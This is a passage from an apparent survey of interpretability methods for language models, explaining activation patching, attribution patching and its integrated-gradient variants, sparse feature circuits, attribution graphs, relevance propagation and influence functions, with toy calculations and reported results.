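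Attribution scores are harder to interpret for hidden neurons than for input features such as debt, because neurons don't come with labels. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) therefore paired each neuron with an image generated to show what it detects. Captum's layer attribution, released in 2019, scores hidden units but leaves users to work out what they represent.

### Swapping one activation

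Most later work is on language models. These read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score called a logit. Each layer usually has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately.

Activation patching measures what one part of a model contributes by replacing its activation with the one it has on a different prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a second, "corrupted" prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and measures how far the logits move from "John"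 towards "Mary".

Patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and both call for a name, so it won't find the parts that recognise the language or the need for a name. Choosing the second prompt is therefore much like choosing a baseline for SHAP. If the giver were Charlie, the comparison would pick out somewhat different parts.

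The direction of the swap also affects which components look important. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring either one in the corrupted run repairs the answer, so both look important, but corrupting only one in the clean run changes nothing, so neither looks important. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found the same problem in 2010 with "1 OR 1", where changing one input leaves the result the same, and solved it by trying every subset of the inputs. That is infeasible even for GPT-2 small, an old and modest language model, because it has 32,491 connections between its parts.

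Although activation patching resembles covering part of a photograph to see whether the classification changes, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) traces it to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues. That study looked for the parts of a language model responsible for gender bias and, according to Nanda, drew heavily on Judea Pearl's work on causal inference.

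### The gradient shortcut

Every swap requires another run of the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once. If a part has activation a on the prompt being run and a′ on the other prompt, the estimated change in the output m is

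(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This is the first-order Taylor estimate, which assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate. It takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many parts the model has. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, though he calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a sensible researcher wouldn't test everything separately.

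In the small credit network from the discussion of Captum, the score is 50 − 0.8h, and the applicant's hidden unit h is 10. If we swap in the value from another applicant, whose h is 0, the estimated effect on the score is (0 − 10) × (−0.8) = 8. The true effect is also 8, because the score is linear in h.

Now suppose that the output depends on a hidden activation through the function that illustrated saturation in the discussion of integrated gradients:

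f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

Changing a from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching finds no effect at all. Starting from the other end gives a different error:

| | From 2 to 0 | From 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −1 | +1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | +2 |
| Change in a × average gradient on the way | −1 | +1 |

The last row applies integrated gradients to a hidden activation. The average gradient is again ½, so the change of −2 gives −1. This result describes only the full swap. As we would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, it doesn't show that lowering a from 2 to 1.9 has no effect.

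In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for single attention heads but bad for the first MLP and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by other means.

Kramár and colleagues studied two ways in which attribution patching misses important parts. One is saturation, as in the table. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token has a gradient near zero, even if a swap would redirect that attention. To fix this, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, rather than using integrated gradients.

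The other failure is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5 percent too large, the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect. To catch such cases, the method repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results.

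On language models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than the alternatives tested, and the two repairs generally helped further. The paper focuses on finding important parts, not measuring the size of each effect, and recommends checking the top candidates with real swaps. A missed part is a bigger problem because it won't be among the candidates checked.

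### Integrated gradients for circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) finds circuits by scoring the connections between a model's parts with attribution patching and removing the least important ones. It reports that this beat all existing automated methods.

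Two papers from March 2024, both co-authored by Yonatan Belinkov, used integrated gradients to deal with saturation. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out that attribution patching has essentially the same formula as an older method for scoring input tokens, for which they cite the DeepLIFT paper. Since integrated gradients had improved on the older method, they expected the technique to improve attribution patching too. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' input embeddings in five proportions, computes a gradient for each blend and averages the gradients.

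They tested it on GPT-2 small. In one task, the model had to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt had "key" instead. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(circuit's performance − performance on corrupted prompts) / (whole model's performance − performance on corrupted prompts)

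A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

| Task | Effect of averaging the gradients |
|---|---|
| Who receives the object | No clear gain: both methods level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | No clear gain: both methods exceed 0.8 |
| An end year later than the start year | About 0.1 higher for small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
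| Verb agreement | Large gain: the plain method fails until the circuit has 1,000 connections |
| Category of a word | Large gain, which grows with the size of the circuit |

On verb agreement, the plain method missed the connection from the input to the first MLP, which a faithful circuit needs. On the first task, circuits built from real swaps soon exceeded 0.8, and neither gradient method came close.

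Hanna and colleagues found only partial support for the idea, suggested by the toy example, that averaging works by making each estimate more accurate. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the effects of real swaps, but its total error wasn't consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of connections worse. It did rank the top 50 or so better, and those matter most for a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues also warn that a very faithful circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer.

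*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) assigned credit to "features" instead of neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. It found these features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons; one, for example, responds to words related to nursing.

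Marks and colleagues vary the hidden activation, as in the toy example, and use ten points. This is slower than blending the inputs because they have to treat successive layers separately. On 30 inputs to Pythia-70M, a small language model, plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They report that integrated gradients improved those estimates significantly, but they show the gain only in plots and don't give a number.

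The paper's most striking result is that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison favours features over neurons as units, but it doesn't measure the benefit of integrated gradients. It also isn't quite even, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error term can carry a lot of information.

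Sparse Feature Circuits used its attribution scores to repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. In the classifier's training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person reviewed the high-scoring features and removed those that seemed to be about gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and accuracy for the group classified least accurately, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent. People in the 2016 LIME experiment had improved a classifier in a similar way by deleting words, but here a person could delete a concept the network had learned, regardless of which words expressed it.

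Both ways of estimating remain in use. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses attribution patching to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find the circuits to change when editing a model's knowledge. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG are limited by needing a corrupted prompt that lines up with the original. Swapping "key" for "keys" produces such a prompt, but it is much less obvious what to compare with an open-ended request.

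### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs need only one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a more readable stand-in for the model, called a replacement model. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads.

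The best replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so the figure might be higher on easier text.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real ones. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations, holding both at the values they have on that prompt. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the original's output, and each feature's input is a plain sum. The weight of the connection from feature s to feature t is

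A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the rate at which the input to t rises with it. This is activation times gradient again, as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. But with everything between the two features frozen, the relation is linear and the gradient can't saturate.

"Circuit Tracing" uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed a feature that promotes "DA". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the "Digital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, the "Analytics" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.8, and an error term adds −0.3. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 1.5 and 1.6, so with the error term the "DA" feature receives 2.8. The −0.3 can't be explained, because error terms have no inputs and no readable meaning.

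A full graph can have millions of connections. By default, the software keeps about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

Matching the original's output on one prompt doesn't show that the replacement works the same way. The imitation models in Microsoft's dashboard have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by changing features inside the original model.

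In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the rough size stayed the same. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

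In broader checks, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of actually removing the first feature. Making the same change in the replacement model and the original produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore a decent guide to which features affect which, but they estimate the size of effects in distant layers poorly.

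Frozen attention causes a more basic problem. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after "(B)", but it couldn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns.

The graphs also leave out inactive features. A feature with zero activation has connections worth zero, just as a black pixel gets zero attribution from integrated gradients with a black baseline. But inactive features can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and explaining why it invents a fact may require knowing what switched them off. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which again requires a second prompt.

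In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that makes the graphs for models whose weights anyone can download. By November, developers had tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, according to *Circuit-Tracer* (2025).

### Relevance propagation and influence functions

Researchers also adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, the usual design for language models. The original rules do not keep the total relevance constant in a transformer, because attention and normalization multiply signals together. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) largely restored this property by treating the attention weights and normalization factors as constants on the backward pass.

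*RelP* (2025) applied relevance propagation to circuit discovery by using its rules instead of the gradient in attribution patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the plain gradient. This is a large improvement, but the plain gradient did exceptionally badly on this kind of component.

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns and normalization denominators, as Ali and colleagues did. That alone doesn't show that the method was derived from theirs, since Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing attention as standard and refer to earlier work on transformer circuits.

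Influence functions, which trace a prediction to training examples, were adopted under the same name and with the same formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of such a model is too large to store, so the paper approximated it layer by layer with much smaller matrices. It also searched only part of the training data. For larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the model's answer, while for small ones they often just shared words. Reversing the order of key phrases in a passage reduced its influence to almost nothing.

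These influence estimates attribute a model's behavior to training data instead of parts of the network, so they are only marginally part of mechanistic interpretability. They also don't predict the result of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues checked them against a smaller change that starts from the trained model. This avoids the noise that complicated earlier tests of influence functions, but it tests a narrower claim.

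### A break with saliency maps, or more of the same?

One view is that mechanistic interpretability began as a break with saliency methods. The complaints in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* support it, and so does the origin of activation patching in causal inference. On this view, researchers who have a list of important parts still have to work out what the parts do and test their account by changing them.

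The other view is that the field continues the older work. Hanna and colleagues improved their method by treating circuit discovery as the attribution problem that others had already studied. Nanda lists integrated gradients and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as related work, though he hadn't seen anyone use gradients to approximate patching. Kramár and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to delete to make it smaller.

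| Newer method | Older counterpart | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG and sparse feature circuits | Integrated gradients | Citation and reused formula |
| *RelP* | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Reused rules |
| Influence functions for language models | Koh and Liang's influence functions | Citation and reused formula |
| Attribution patching | Gradient times the difference from a reference | Same formula, derived as a shortcut for activation patching |
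| Activation patching | Covering parts of an image | Resemblance only |
| Replacement model | Surrogate models | Resemblance only |

The case for continuity is strongest for the estimation methods, which took both their formulas and their weaknesses from attribution methods. Saturation is still a problem, and so is the choice of baseline, which is now a choice of prompt. Unrealistic inputs are also still a problem. Setting an activation to zero can put a network in a state it never reaches on real text. Taking the replacement value from a real prompt helps, but no prompt may produce the resulting combination of old and new activations.

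The case that mechanistic interpretability broke with attribution methods rests on what researchers do after they have the scores. In the addition example, they could explain how the model reached 95 and test that explanation by interfering with one step, whereas a bar chart of SHAP values doesn't show any steps. But for the question about the war, the graph only listed features that counted towards "B", which is still feature attribution, even though the features are inside the network.
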